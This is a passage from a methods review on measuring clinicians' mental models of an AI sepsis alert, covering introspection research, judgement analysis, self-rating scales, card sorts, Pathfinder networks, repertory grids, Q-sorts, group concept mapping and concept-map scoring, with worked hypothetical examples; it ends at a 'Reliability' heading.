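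Maier also showed some participants a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one, the swinging cord. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped and the swinging cord had not. Forgetting does not fully explain this result, because they could report what they had seen but not which hint had made the difference.

Ericsson and Simon held that people stop attending to the intermediate steps of a task as they practise it, so an expert may have less to report than a novice. A consultant who recognises sepsis at a glance may be unable to say which signs she relied on. Asking her to explain may also change her judgement. In one study that Ericsson and Simon discuss, psychologists who had to explain their clinical judgements took two or three times as long as those who worked silently, and seemed to change how they weighted the information.

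The two sides partly agree. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are paying attention to, what they intend and what has happened to them. They also expected people to give correct reasons when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals, or when they are following a rule someone has taught them. A researcher can therefore put reasonable trust in a doctor who says, soon after the event, that she saw the alert before she examined the patient, or that she always repeats the lactate test when the alert fires.

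A clinician's account of how much the alert swayed her deserves less trust. Her answer to a general question such as "How do you use the alert?" deserves even less, because she has to summarise many half-remembered shifts. Specific details make her account more credible. If she says only that she considered the alert, she may be saying what a careful doctor would say. If she remembers that the score had doubled since midnight, and the record confirms it, she probably did look at the score, but this doesn't show that it changed her decision.

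Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to overlook the influence of things that did not happen. A doctor might feel reassured when no alert appears but attribute her decision entirely to the patient's normal temperature.

The dispute is about people's reports on their own thinking, but much of a clinician's mental model consists of beliefs about the tool. A doctor who says "the score goes up when someone orders antibiotics" is describing the alert, which she can do without examining her own thinking. Interviews are more reliable for collecting beliefs like this than for collecting reasons for decisions. Her account of whether the belief affected what she did for a particular patient is weak evidence, because it is a report about what caused her own decision.

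### Judgement analysis

Judgement analysis uses a clinician's decisions to estimate what influences her, then compares that estimate with what she says influences her. The researcher writes descriptions of many "paper patients" who differ in a few pieces of information, called cues, and the clinician rates each patient. A regression finds the equation that best predicts her ratings from the cues, and this equation gives an estimate of how much weight she gave each cue. The researcher also asks her to state the weights herself.

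Suppose a doctor rates, from 0 to 100, how likely she would be to treat each of eight hypothetical patients for sepsis. For each patient, she is told whether there is a fever, what the lactate level is, and whether the sepsis alert has fired.

| Fever | Lactate | Alert | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Normal | Silent | 5 |
| No | Normal | Fired | 25 |
| No | High | Silent | 45 |
| No | High | Fired | 85 |
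| Yes | Normal | Silent | 15 |
| Yes | Normal | Fired | 55 |
| Yes | High | Silent | 75 |
| Yes | High | Fired | 95 |

Her average rating is 65 when the alert has fired and 35 when it is silent, a difference of 30 points. The same calculation gives 50 points for a high lactate and 20 for a fever. Because each combination of cues appears exactly once, the regression produces the same figures:

rating = 20 × fever + 50 × high lactate + 30 × alert

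Each cue counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The equation comes within five points of every rating. The researcher then asks the doctor to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each influenced her. She gives 60 to lactate, 35 to fever and 5 to the alert. She believes she hardly uses the alert, but it moved her ratings more than fever did.

A real study needs many more patient cases, and should repeat some to check whether the doctor is consistent. Nisbett and Wilson discuss Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein's 1971 review of such studies, which mostly covered clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from personality test scores and stockbrokers assessing shares. Every study that allowed a comparison between stated and calculated weights found serious discrepancies, but almost all also found at least some correspondence.

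Nisbett and Wilson suspected that this partial success came from training. A psychologist who has learned that a high score on one scale suggests schizophrenia can say she gives that scale a large weight without examining her own thinking. They suggested a control: also asking her what weights a typical colleague would use. She shows insight into her own judgement only if the weights she states for herself predict her ratings better than those she attributes to the colleague. By this reasoning, a doctor may describe her use of lactate fairly well because medical training covers it, but do worse with a new alert she hasn't been taught to weigh.

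The calculated weights are an imperfect standard for judging self-reports, too. Fever and high lactate often occur together in real patients, so it is hard for a regression to separate their effects. Researchers can vary the two independently in paper patients, but some of the combinations may then look odd to a clinician. The weights also depend on the range of cases. If every patient in the set had a nearly normal lactate, lactate would seem not to matter to her.

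A larger problem is that the doctor may treat the same cue differently in different patients. Suppose an alert raises her rating by 30 points, except for patients on chemotherapy, where she ignores it because she considers it unreliable. If half the paper patients are on chemotherapy, a regression with a single weight for the alert will estimate its effect at 15 points, which is wrong for every patient. It also won't show her belief about the error boundary. The researcher can add a separate term for alerts in chemotherapy patients, but only if he thinks of it. If she says "It depends on the patient", she describes her judgments better than the simple equation does.

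Dividing up 100 points is also an unfamiliar task. A doctor who does it badly might still recognise her own weights if the researcher showed her several sets, since recognising something is often easier than describing it.

All these weights describe how she judges patients, including how much she uses the alert. The researcher can get closer to her model of the alert itself by having her estimate how likely it is to fire for each paper patient. A regression on those estimates gives the weights she attributes to the tool, which the researcher can compare with the reference model.

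### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, a tendency that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002 as the illusion of explanatory depth. In the basic procedure, people rate their understanding of a familiar device, such as a zip, write a step-by-step explanation of how it works, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating is usually lower, because people notice what they can't explain when they try.

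The procedure would work with the sepsis alert. A doctor might rate her understanding at six out of seven, find that she can't explain why the alert so often comes late, and lower her rating to three. But writing an explanation exposes gaps more readily than mistakes. A second doctor might explain fluently but wrongly that the alert allows for a weakened immune system, and keep her rating at six because she didn't notice the error. Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Is a Process* that apparent understanding can fail when someone tests it in a slightly different context. Asking the second doctor what the alert would do for a chemotherapy patient without a fever could reveal her error, if somebody checked her answer against the alert.

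Explanations from an AI system can strengthen the illusion. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises an experiment by Chromik and colleagues on local explanations, which account for one output at a time. Insufficient explanations gave people, especially non-experts in the subject, a false sense of understanding. They rated their own understanding lower after a test of their mental models.

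The same could happen with an alert that lists the reasons for each score. A nurse who reads that lactate and heart rate raised a patient's score learns something about that patient. After reading fifty such lists, she may feel that she knows the alert well, although none of them showed that the alert has no information about the immune system.

### Rating one's own understanding

Many researchers simply ask people to rate statements such as "I understand how this system works". They usually combine several statements into a scale and check whether people answer them consistently. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* statements whose answers have a similar spread and an average correlation of *r* with one another,

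α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Alpha approaches 1 as the answers move together more closely. It also rises as the researcher adds similar statements, so a scale can score well partly because it includes several nearly identical ones.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a scale for how well users feel able to predict a system's behaviour. They reduced 60 statements to six, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." For the final selection, 200 crowdworkers each rated one of five versions of an imaginary program that sorted coloured shapes. The average correlation between the six statements was 0.804, which gives a standardised Cronbach's alpha of 0.96. The ratings also differed between versions that were easier or harder to predict, which suggests that the scale measures more than a general tendency to agree.

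A high alpha shows that people's answers to the six statements were consistent with one another, but the impression behind those answers may be wrong. Schuff and colleagues tested this with another 200 crowdworkers and a working program that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program added up scores for individual words and handled negation badly, so it labelled "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw 20 examples, predicted the program's labels for new sentences, and then completed the scale.

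Alpha was still high, at 0.87, but the correlation between people's ratings and the accuracy of their predictions was only 0.05, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding random noise to the program made people's predictions less accurate but did not lower their ratings. Presenting the same explanatory information as highlighted text instead of a bar chart raised the ratings but did not improve predictions.

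A more flexible statistical model did link higher ratings with moderately better predictions. It allowed for curved relationships and accounted for trust, time spent and several other factors. Schuff and colleagues therefore conclude that the ratings carry some information about accuracy. That may be true of their data, but a hospital with only its staff's ratings could not use them to identify who understands a tool.

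Schuff and colleagues suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth may explain why the noise did not lower people's ratings. Participants could judge the mood of a review for themselves, and may have mistaken this for knowledge of how the program would judge it. They had no such familiarity with the imaginary shape-sorter's task. If this explanation is right, clinicians may be especially prone to the illusion, because a doctor who knows a great deal about sepsis could easily feel that she understands a sepsis alert. But the participants were new to the program. A clinician who has used a tool for years might judge her own understanding of it better, at least for the errors she sees.

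Satisfaction is an even less direct measure. Shymanski and colleagues had 189 people practise choosing the age at which someone should start claiming an American state pension. After each practice case, one group received useful explanations from an AI agent, a second received empty ones that added no information, and a third received none. On a later test without help, the group with useful explanations made smaller errors than the group with empty ones, yet people found the two kinds equally satisfying. Because the agent's answers were also the correct answers to the pension problem, the test could not separate knowledge of pensions from knowledge of the agent, but the study still shows that people may be just as pleased with an explanation that teaches them nothing.

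Self-ratings are more useful when combined with a test of understanding than when used alone. If two nurses are equally bad at predicting an alert's behavior, the one who rates her understanding highly is probably more likely to miss its errors than the one who knows she predicts it badly. People can also underrate their learning. Schuff and colleagues cite research in which students who participated actively in class learned more than those who listened to a lecture, but felt they had learned less.

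Surveys of clinicians often collect only ratings. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at an American health system, 35 of whom had never used AI in their clinical work. The scales for perceptions of AI, trust, and priorities for introducing AI had alphas between 0.74 and 0.89. The answers show where clinicians were wary. For example, 75% said they would trust AI for stable patients, but only 44% for the critically ill. None of the survey's topics tested what clinicians knew about a particular tool.

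In the same survey, 79% agreed that understanding an AI system's outputs increases trust. This causal claim is so plausible that clinicians could agree with it even if understanding an output had never changed their own trust.

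## Card sorts, similarity ratings and repertory grids

In the methods below, a clinician judges which things belong together, or how strongly she agrees with a set of statements, instead of explaining the tool or rating her own understanding. The researcher then looks for a pattern in many of these judgements to infer something about her mental model. People tend to group things they think of as related, so the pattern may reflect how she organises her knowledge, including parts she would struggle to put into words.

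### Open and closed card sorts

In a card sort, the researcher writes each item on a card and the clinician arranges the cards in piles by similarity. For the sepsis alert, the items might be its six inputs. In an open sort, she makes as many piles as she likes and names them herself. The names are useful because two people can make the same pile for different reasons. In a closed sort, the researcher names the piles in advance and she assigns the cards to them.

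A doctor asked only to group similar items will probably put the bedside measurements in one pile and the blood tests in another. She learned that division at medical school, so it reveals little about how she thinks the alert works. Asking her to group the items by how they affect the risk score gets closer to her model of the tool. A closed sort could go further, with one pile for information the alert uses, another for information it doesn't, and some extra cards such as "immune status". The researcher could then mark each placement right or wrong against the reference model. An open sort can't be marked this way, because a learned model doesn't divide its inputs into groups.

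*Evaluation of the Perceived Persuasiveness Questionnaire* (Beerlage-de Jong, Kip and Kelders, 2020) used a closed sort to check a questionnaire about health technology. In an online course, 398 participants sorted its 31 items into the nine qualities it was designed to measure. Average agreement with the designers was above 50% for four qualities, including credibility and social support. Participants often put items about help with the user's main task under persuasiveness or effectiveness instead.

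All the items were about the running app Runkeeper, but participants did not need to use it. They only had to understand the sentence "Using Runkeeper is difficult" to put it under effort. Similarly, a nurse could sort statements about the sepsis alert sensibly without knowing whether any were true.

### From piles to clusters

Suppose two clinicians do an open sort of the alert's inputs. Clinician A puts heart rate, respiratory rate and temperature in one pile, lactate and white cells in a second, and the antibiotic order on its own. Clinician B makes the same piles, except that temperature goes with lactate and white cells.

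Six cards make 15 pairs. For each clinician, the researcher records a 1 for every pair the clinician put in the same pile and a 0 for every other pair. Adding these records across clinicians gives a co-occurrence matrix, which here contains the number of clinicians who put each pair together.

| | Heart rate | Respiratory rate | Temperature | Lactate | White cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 2 | | | | |
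| Temperature | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Lactate | 0 | 0 | 1 | | |
| White cells | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Antibiotic order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hierarchical clustering joins the most similar items first, then joins the resulting clusters step by step. Heart rate joins respiratory rate, and lactate joins white cells. Temperature is equally similar to both clusters, so the software breaks the tie by an arbitrary rule. The tree diagram may group temperature with the vital signs, although only Clinician A did so.

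Many researchers first convert the counts to distances. Kampen, Hageman and colleagues (2025), in *The validity of concept mapping*, give the usual formula for the distance between items *j* and *k*:

*d*<sub>jk</sub> = √ Σ<sub>h</sub> (*c*<sub>jh</sub> − *c*<sub>kh</sub>)²

Here *c*<sub>jh</sub> is the number of people who put items *j* and *h* in the same pile, and the sum runs over all the items. Two items are close if people tended to group them with the same other items. If each item is counted as being in the same pile as itself, the distance from heart rate is 4.0 to lactate and 3.6 to the antibiotic order. Neither clinician put heart rate with either of them, so the difference comes from the formula and the size of the piles.

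### How alike are two sorts?

Clinicians A and B each join four pairs of cards, and two of those pairs are the same. The Jaccard index divides the shared pairs by the pairs that at least one clinician joined, which gives 2/6, or 0.33. The Rand index also counts the nine pairs that both left apart as agreement and divides by all 15 pairs, which gives 11/15, or 0.73. Depending on the index, a researcher could report that the clinicians mostly disagree or mostly agree, although their sorts differ only in where they placed the temperature card.

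When piles are small, most pairs of cards are in different piles, and the Rand index counts every pair that both clinicians separate as agreement. Suppose the researcher adds four cards and both clinicians put each one in its own pile. There are now 45 pairs, and the clinicians still differ on four. The Rand index rises to 0.91, while the Jaccard index stays at 0.33.

The Jaccard index, however, does not count it as agreement that both clinicians set the antibiotic order apart, and it can give higher scores to people who make large piles. Suppose Clinician C puts all five measurements in one pile and leaves the antibiotic order alone. She joins ten pairs, including all four that A joined. A is then more similar to C (0.40) than to B (0.33) on the Jaccard index, but more similar to B (0.73) than to C (0.60) on the Rand index.

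Correcting for chance agreement removes most of this contrast. Cohen's kappa is 0.32 for A and B and 0.31 for A and C when the clinicians are treated as coders and the pairs as the statements they code. Studies that publish the piles let readers see which groupings produced such figures.

### Similarity ratings and Pathfinder

A card is either in a pile or not, so a sort doesn't show how closely two items are related. In pairwise similarity rating, the clinician rates this for every pair of items, for example from 1 (very close) to 7 (unrelated). This is more precise but slower, since six items need 15 ratings and 31 items need 465.

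Pathfinder is an algorithm that turns such ratings into a network. It begins with a link between every pair of items, whose length is the rated distance, and drops a link if there is a shorter indirect path. Politowicz, Sato and colleagues, in *Pathfinder Networks for Measuring Operator Mental Model Structure*, define the length of a path with *k* links as

*W* = (*w*<sub>1</sub><sup>r</sup> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub><sup>r</sup>)<sup>1/r</sup>

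Researchers usually set *r* to infinity, which makes the length of a path equal to its longest link. They usually set *q*, the maximum number of links in a path, to one less than the number of items, which allows every useful path. Together these settings leave the fewest links in the network.

Suppose a nurse rates white cells and temperature as 1 apart, temperature and the antibiotic order as 2 apart, and white cells and the antibiotic order as 3 apart. The largest step on the path through temperature is 2, which is less than 3, so the algorithm drops the direct link between white cells and the antibiotic order. If *r* were 1, the algorithm would add the steps and keep the direct link, because the indirect path would also have a length of 3. The nurse's network depends on *r* as well as on her ratings, and a missing link doesn't mean that she considers two items unrelated.

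To compare two networks, researchers commonly apply the Jaccard index to their links.

Politowicz and colleagues tested the method on 48 students, who read 13 slides about an invented autopilot. For half the students, the last three slides explained more about the autopilot, including two reasons it might fail to avoid a collision. All the students then rated how closely eight concepts were related, and the researchers compared the networks built from these ratings with one based on the fuller slides.

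The networks of students who had read the fuller slides shared an average of 5.21 links with the reference network, compared with 4.42 for the other students, a statistically significant difference. The Jaccard measure, which also penalises extra links, averaged 0.37 and 0.32, and this difference was not significant. The fuller slides also raised scores on a ten-question true-or-false test from 5.33 to 6.33. The networks therefore showed some effect of four minutes' training, but whether the students had moved closer to the reference depended on the measure used.

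The experiment also provides some evidence on whether the ratings are repeatable. Each student rated every pair twice in the same session, and on average the two ratings differed for more than half of the pairs. Most of the differences were probably small, since the average difference across all pairs was about 0.8 of a point. Politowicz and colleagues averaged the two ratings to reduce the noise.

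They also calculated each student's coherence, a measure of whether the ratings fit together. If someone rates A as close to B and B as close to C, they should also rate A as fairly close to C. Values below 0.15 may mean that the person doesn't understand the concepts. Both groups averaged above 0.15, but 42% of the students with the basic slides and 21% of those with the fuller ones fell below it. Clinicians who use a tool every day would probably give more coherent ratings than students who had just read about one, but a group average could still hide individuals whose networks mean very little.

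### Repertory grids

In a card sort or similarity rating, the researcher chooses the items and often the terms of comparison. The repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly introduced in the 1950s, lets participants supply those terms. The researcher presents three items and asks how two of them resemble each other and differ from the third. The answer defines a scale between two opposites, called a construct. After several rounds with different sets of three, the participant rates every item on every construct.

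For a decision tool, the items could be patients. A researcher might describe a woman with pneumonia and a fever, a man on routine antibiotics after bowel surgery, and a man on chemotherapy who has sepsis but no fever, then ask a doctor how the alert treats two of them alike and the third differently. The doctor might say that it fires for the first two but not for the third. Adding a fourth patient and making more comparisons might produce the following grid.

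| Patient | No fever (1) to fever (5) | Alert silent (1) to firing (5) | Alert misleading (1) to helpful (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia with fever | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bowel surgery, routine antibiotics, no infection | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Chemotherapy, sepsis without fever | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Broken hip, no infection | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The doctor expects a false alarm for the surgical patient and a missed case for the man on chemotherapy. Both expectations are functional beliefs about the error boundary, and the researcher can check them by running the model on similar patients. Correlations between the columns show which distinctions she associates with each other, although four patients are far too few for a stable estimate.

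The choice of patients limits what a grid can reveal. Without the man on chemotherapy, the doctor could not have shown that she expects the alert to miss him. The grid also leaves out her reasons. Her ratings would be the same whether she thinks the alert misses him because he has no fever or because it has no information about his immune system. People also tend to mention the first difference they notice, such as the patients' ages, so the researcher has to keep asking about the alert.

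### Q-sorts

In a Q-sort, participants arrange statements from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement, usually in a fixed pattern with room for only a few at each end, so they have to decide which statements matter most to them. The researcher correlates each person's arrangement with everyone else's, then uses factor analysis to find groups of people who arranged the statements in similar ways and so share a viewpoint.

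In *Typology of civil engineers’ mental model about artificial intelligence*, Feili, Rajabi Shabankareh and colleagues (2026) had 11 civil engineers place 31 statements on a nine-point scale. The engineers could put any number of statements at each point, so the task was closer to ordinary rating than to a strict Q-sort. The analysis produced three viewpoints: hopeful but concerned, preoccupied with AI as a black box, and focused on results.

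Q-sort researchers often use small samples because they want to find the range of viewpoints, not estimate how common each one is. Feili and colleagues say studies usually have 8 to 40 participants, and they consider four to six people enough to define a viewpoint. Two viewpoints in their own study fell short of that standard, with three engineers defining the black-box viewpoint and two defining the results-oriented one.

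Only two engineers repeated the sort, after one week and again after two. Their repeat sorts correlated with their first sorts at between 0.76 and 0.82. These correlations are respectable, but two people are too few to show that the method is repeatable, and neither held the results-oriented viewpoint.

The study uses "mental model" for something closer to an attitude or a general view of AI. Its statements cover topics such as whether AI saves time and whether engineers see it as a threat to their jobs. A Q-sort about a particular tool could instead include factual claims, such as "The sepsis alert usually fires after a doctor has suspected sepsis." The researcher could then check whether each viewpoint was accurate.

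### Group concept mapping

Group concept mapping pools many people's sorts to show how a group organises a topic. Unlike ordinary concept mapping, it does not have participants draw labelled diagrams. *Application of Group Concept Mapping in Medical and Public Health Education* (Rosas, 2026) describes the procedure. Participants might complete a prompt such as "The sepsis alert is misleading when …", and the researchers edit the answers into a list of distinct statements. Each participant then sorts the statements into piles and rates them, for instance on importance.

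The researchers combine the sorts in a co-occurrence matrix, which shows how many participants put each pair of statements in the same group. They then use multidimensional scaling to place the statements on a two-dimensional map, with statements that were often sorted together close to each other. Finally, they use cluster analysis to divide the map into themes, which the participants help to interpret.

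A flat map can't preserve every relationship in the matrix. Researchers measure the mismatch as stress, which is zero for a perfect fit. Across 96 maps, *A systematic review of concept mapping dissertations* (2017) found a mean stress of 0.26. A simulation cited in *Use of a group concept mapping approach to define learning outcomes* suggests that, with 100 items, a random arrangement has about a 1% chance of a stress below 0.39. A stress below that threshold is therefore good evidence that the sorts have some structure, but this is an easy test to pass.

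Stress measures how well a map fits one set of sorts. It can't show whether people would sort the statements the same way again, but some researchers also treat it as a measure of reliability. For example, *Inclusive and effective teaching of Nature-Based Social Prescribing* describes a stress value of 0.33 as a reliable result.

Split-half reliability is a better check. The researcher divides the participants in half, analyses each half separately and correlates the results. *Co-developing equity-oriented neighbourhood care for children and young people*, a London study that included health professionals, treats a correlation of at least 0.70 as acceptable.

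The broadest evidence on reliability is Rosas and Kane's 2012 analysis of 69 studies, which reported very strong reliability for both the sorting and the ratings. *Use of a group concept mapping approach to define learning outcomes* cites it in support of the method. Rosas is affiliated with Concept Systems, which makes software for group concept mapping, so an independent replication would be valuable. The review of dissertations found that most considered reliability and validity, but only a minority formally assessed them.

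High split-half reliability also applies only to the group. Pooling many sorts tends to cancel out individual inconsistencies, so two halves of a hospital's staff could produce almost the same map even if many nurses would sort the cards differently next month. Researchers can only find out how stable one nurse's sort is by asking her to repeat it.

Often, not every participant completes the sorting. In *How would you like to be helped?*, a study of support for people with mental-health problems who are looking for work, only 28 of 63 participants did. By the study's standard, 27 participants are enough for a reliable map and a range of perspectives. A group that size may give a stable average, but the people who sorted the statements may have differed from those who did not.

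Adding participants doesn't help if they sort by different principles. Kampen and colleagues showed this with a simulated pack of 54 playing cards, including two wild cards. Twenty simulated participants sorted the cards by suit and twenty by rank, each with 90% accuracy. On the standard map, the cards appeared to have been sorted by suit, with no sign that half the participants had used rank. Kampen and colleagues recovered both principles by grouping the participants by how they had sorted before grouping the cards.

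The flat map also obscured the number of groups. Even when Kampen and colleagues analysed only the simulated participants who had sorted by rank, it seemed to show about four groups instead of the correct 11. Clustering the full distance matrix recovered all 11. Real people don't sort as neatly as simulated ones, so this result does not show how often published maps are wrong. But doctors might well sort statements about an alert by diagnosis while nurses sort them by what they have to do next, and a single map could misrepresent both.

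### Clinicians' sorts of AI tools

Published card sorts by clinicians about AI tools seem to be rare, although the medical literature may contain some under other names. Rosas lists many studies in which medical students, teachers and health professionals mapped topics such as curricula, well-being and feedback, so the task itself does not explain the apparent shortage.

Card sorting is also uncommon in the development of digital health products. *Methods for Human-Centered eHealth Development* (Kip, Keizer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 160 studies that drew on one design framework. Nine used card sorting, eight of them in the design phase. Developers traditionally use card sorts to arrange information so that people can find it, and a sort done for that purpose can improve a menu without showing what anyone believes about an algorithm.

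*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI treatment recommendations, used affinity diagramming to group participants' coded views into themes. This resembles an open card sort, except that the researchers did the sorting. The themes therefore show how the researchers organised the clinicians' views, and the clinicians might have grouped them differently.

### What a grouping leaves out

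A clinician can sort only the cards she receives, so if none mentions immune status, her piles can't show whether she knows that the alert lacks this information. Adding irrelevant cards can help. Politowicz and colleagues, for example, included "landing gear", which none of their slides mentioned. *Card Sorting Simulator* (2025) warns that researchers' choices in planning and analysing a sort can introduce bias, and proposes having a language model sort the cards before participants do. This may expose confusing wording, but it can't reveal what the staff of a particular ward believe.

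Even with a good set of cards, a sort leaves out much of a clinician's mental model. A nurse who puts temperature and lactate in the same pile may think that both raise the score, that infection affects both, or that both reach the record late. The pile doesn't show whether she has a cause in mind or, if she does, which one.

Card sorts and similarity ratings also don't show which of two things a doctor thinks causes the other. One doctor may know that antibiotic orders raise the alert's score, while another thinks that the alert prompts doctors to order antibiotics. Both could put "antibiotic order" and "alert fires" in the same pile or rate them as closely related. Asking the doctors why they grouped the cards would distinguish these beliefs, but the researcher would then be relying on an interview.

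Placing a card in a single pile also cannot show that a belief depends on conditions. A doctor may trust the alert when it stays silent for most patients, but disregard its silence for those on chemotherapy. If there is one card for the alert staying silent, she can put it under "reassuring" or "not reassuring", but neither expresses her belief. The researcher can solve this by writing separate cards for the two kinds of patient, but, as in judgement analysis, only if he thinks of the distinction beforehand.

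Failures are hard to represent for the same reason. The fuller autopilot slides presented another aircraft's angle of approach as a possible source of failure. A student who linked this angle to collision avoidance might have understood the warning, or might have thought that the autopilot used the angle to avoid collisions successfully. A researcher who wants to know when a clinician expects a tool to fail can ask her to sort patients into those it will handle correctly and those it won't. But she is then making predictions, which the researcher has to check against what the tool does.

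## Concept maps and causal diagrams

A concept map can show which of two things a clinician thinks causes the other, which a card sort cannot, because she draws an arrow between them and labels it with their relationship. One person draws each map, whereas group concept mapping pools input from several people.

### Drawing a map

The researcher starts with a focus question, such as "What makes the sepsis alert fire, and when does it fail?" A vaguer question like "What do you know about the sepsis alert?" might produce a map about who receives the alert and how to silence it. The participant puts concepts in boxes, arranges them, and draws arrows between the ones she considers related. She labels each arrow so that the two boxes and the label read as a short sentence, for example "antibiotic order – raises – risk score". Researchers usually score these short sentences, which are called propositions.

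Several propositions can form a chain. If a doctor draws arrows from "suspected infection" to "antibiotic order" to "risk score" to "alert", her map explains why the alert often comes after a doctor has suspected sepsis.

Drawing concept maps takes practice. *On the Use of Concept Maps as an Assessment Tool in Science* (Ruiz-Primo, 2000) reviews studies in which Ruiz-Primo's group at Stanford spent about 50 minutes training school students to draw maps, using topics such as the water cycle. In *Concept Map Assessment of Classroom Learning* (McClure, Sonak and Suen, 1999), undergraduates trained for 90 minutes and then took an average of 29 minutes to map 20 concepts, and few wards could spare a nurse for those two hours.

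### Causal diagrams

In a causal diagram, also called an influence diagram, every arrow means that one thing influences another. An arrow may have a plus sign instead of a label if more of the first thing leads to more of the second, or a minus sign if it leads to less. The arrow's thickness can show how strong the influence is.

Multiplying the signs along a path gives the direction of that path's overall effect. If a nurse draws a minus arrow from paracetamol to temperature and a plus arrow from temperature to the risk score, her diagram implies that paracetamol makes the alert less likely to fire. She may never have thought of this, and the researcher can ask whether she believes it.

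A concept map can express some beliefs that a causal diagram can't. For example, a nurse can write in a concept map that the risk score "takes no account of" immune status, but in a causal diagram she can only leave out the arrow from immune status to the score. The missing arrow may mean either that she thinks there is no influence or that she never considered the question.

Researchers can also draw the diagrams themselves. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* (van den Broek, Luomba and colleagues, 2021) describes an approach from risk communication in which experts draw a reference diagram and researchers compare it with what lay people say in interviews. The researchers then use a larger survey to measure how common each misconception is. A hospital could use the same approach to find out how many of its staff believe that an alert takes immune status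 into account.

### What the materials give away

Ruiz-Primo and Shavelson (1996), in *Problems and Issues in the Use of Concept Maps in Science Assessment*, found that researchers had used many combinations of task, response format and scoring system but had paid little attention to the reliability and validity of any of them. An important difference between the tasks is how much of the map the researcher supplies.

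A doctor who starts with a blank sheet gets only the focus question, so if "antibiotic order" appears on her map, she thought of it herself. But free maps are hard to compare, because each has its own set of concepts, and people can fill them with true but trivial statements. In one of the Stanford studies, 40 chemistry students each drew one map with ten concepts of their own and two with ten supplied concepts. Some chose a very general concept, such as "chemistry," and linked others to it, which gave them many accurate but irrelevant propositions. Average scores in the two formats differed significantly only after the researchers removed the irrelevant concepts.

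Supplying the concepts makes maps comparable, but it also gives doctors hints. A doctor who sees a box labelled "antibiotic order" can infer that antibiotics probably have something to do with the alert, and can then easily guess that an arrow should go from that box to "risk score". Adding boxes for things the alert ignores, such as blood pressure, makes guesses more likely to be wrong. The researcher still can't tell whether the doctor would have thought of antibiotics without the box.

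A fill-in map shows the participant even more of the answer. The researcher takes the reference map, blanks out some concepts or labels, and lists the missing terms. The participant can see which concepts are connected and can often work out the last answers by elimination. If the only gap left is the first box in "… – raises – risk score" and the only term left is "antibiotic order", she can fill it in correctly without knowing that an antibiotic order raises the score.

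The Stanford group compared these formats with 152 students, who drew a map from 20 supplied concepts and later completed two fill-in maps, one with missing concepts and one with missing labels. Their fill-in scores were close to the maximum, but their drawn maps showed only partial knowledge. The correlation between the two kinds of score averaged 0.46, so a student who did well on one could do badly on the other. Ruiz-Primo notes that this figure may be lower because the fill-in scores were bunched together.

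In a further study, six students and two teachers thought aloud while drawing and filling in maps. They gave more explanations and voiced more conceptual errors when drawing. For a researcher who wants to find clinicians' misconceptions about a tool, this is a good reason to have them draw maps.

### Scoring two maps of the sepsis alert

Suppose the reference map for the sepsis alert has 12 propositions. A doctor and a nurse each draw a map with 10, six of which match the reference.

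| Proposition in the reference map | Doctor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate – affects – risk score | No | Yes |
| Respiratory rate – affects – risk score | No | No |
| Temperature – affects – risk score | Yes | Yes |
| Lactate – affects – risk score | Yes | Yes |
| White cell count – affects – risk score | Yes | Yes |
| Antibiotic order – raises – risk score | Yes | No |
| Score above the threshold – sets off – alert | Yes | Yes |
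| Suspected infection – leads to – antibiotic order | No | No |
| Past admissions – provided the data for – model | No | No |
| Model – recalculates every hour – risk score | No | No |
| Risk score – takes no account of – immune status | No | No |
| Alert – misses – immunosuppressed patients with sepsis but no fever | Yes | Yes |

Completeness is the share of the reference propositions that a clinician included, here 6/12, or 50%. Correctness is the share of the clinician's propositions that are right. If the other four propositions on each map are wrong, such as "blood pressure – affects – risk score", correctness is 6/10, or 60%. A clinician who drew only two links, both correct, would score 100% for correctness but 17% for completeness, so neither figure is enough alone. In the Stanford studies, completeness distinguished between students more clearly than correctness did.

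The doctor's and the nurse's maps have identical scores. The only difference is that the doctor included the antibiotic order and left out heart rate, while the nurse did the opposite. Forgetting heart rate probably does little harm. But a nurse who doesn't know that the alert depends partly on antibiotic orders may be too easily reassured when it doesn't fire for a patient nobody has examined, since nobody will have ordered antibiotics for that patient either.

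The researcher can weight each proposition by what might happen to a patient if the clinician didn't know it. If the antibiotic link and the missed patients are worth five points each and the other ten propositions one point each, the maximum is 20. The doctor then scores 14, or 70%, and the nurse 10, or 50%. But the nurse could also reach 14 by adding respiratory rate, the hourly calculation, the past admissions, and the link from suspected infection to antibiotic orders. She would still not know that those orders raise the tool's score. Reporting each critical proposition separately, as present or absent, is safer because less important propositions then can't make up for a missing critical one.

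False beliefs also differ in their consequences. Ruiz-Primo describes a scale that gives four points for an excellent proposition and none for an incorrect one. On that scale, a clinician who wrongly thinks the alert uses blood pressure gets the same zero for that link as one who wrongly thinks it accounts for a weakened immune system, although the second belief is far more dangerous. Researchers could subtract points for dangerous errors if they agree on the penalties before seeing any maps.

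The reference map may be wrong. In the procedure that Ruiz-Primo describes, a panel agrees on the key concepts, each member draws a map, and the researchers keep the links that appear on at least 80% of the maps, then discuss the result until everyone agrees. This works for school chemistry, where the experts know the answers, but for a clinical tool it could remove important links. If only one engineer on a panel of ten has noticed that antibiotic orders affect the score, the 80% rule excludes that link unless she persuades the others during the discussion. Changing one input at a time and watching the score settles such questions better than a vote.

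### Reliability

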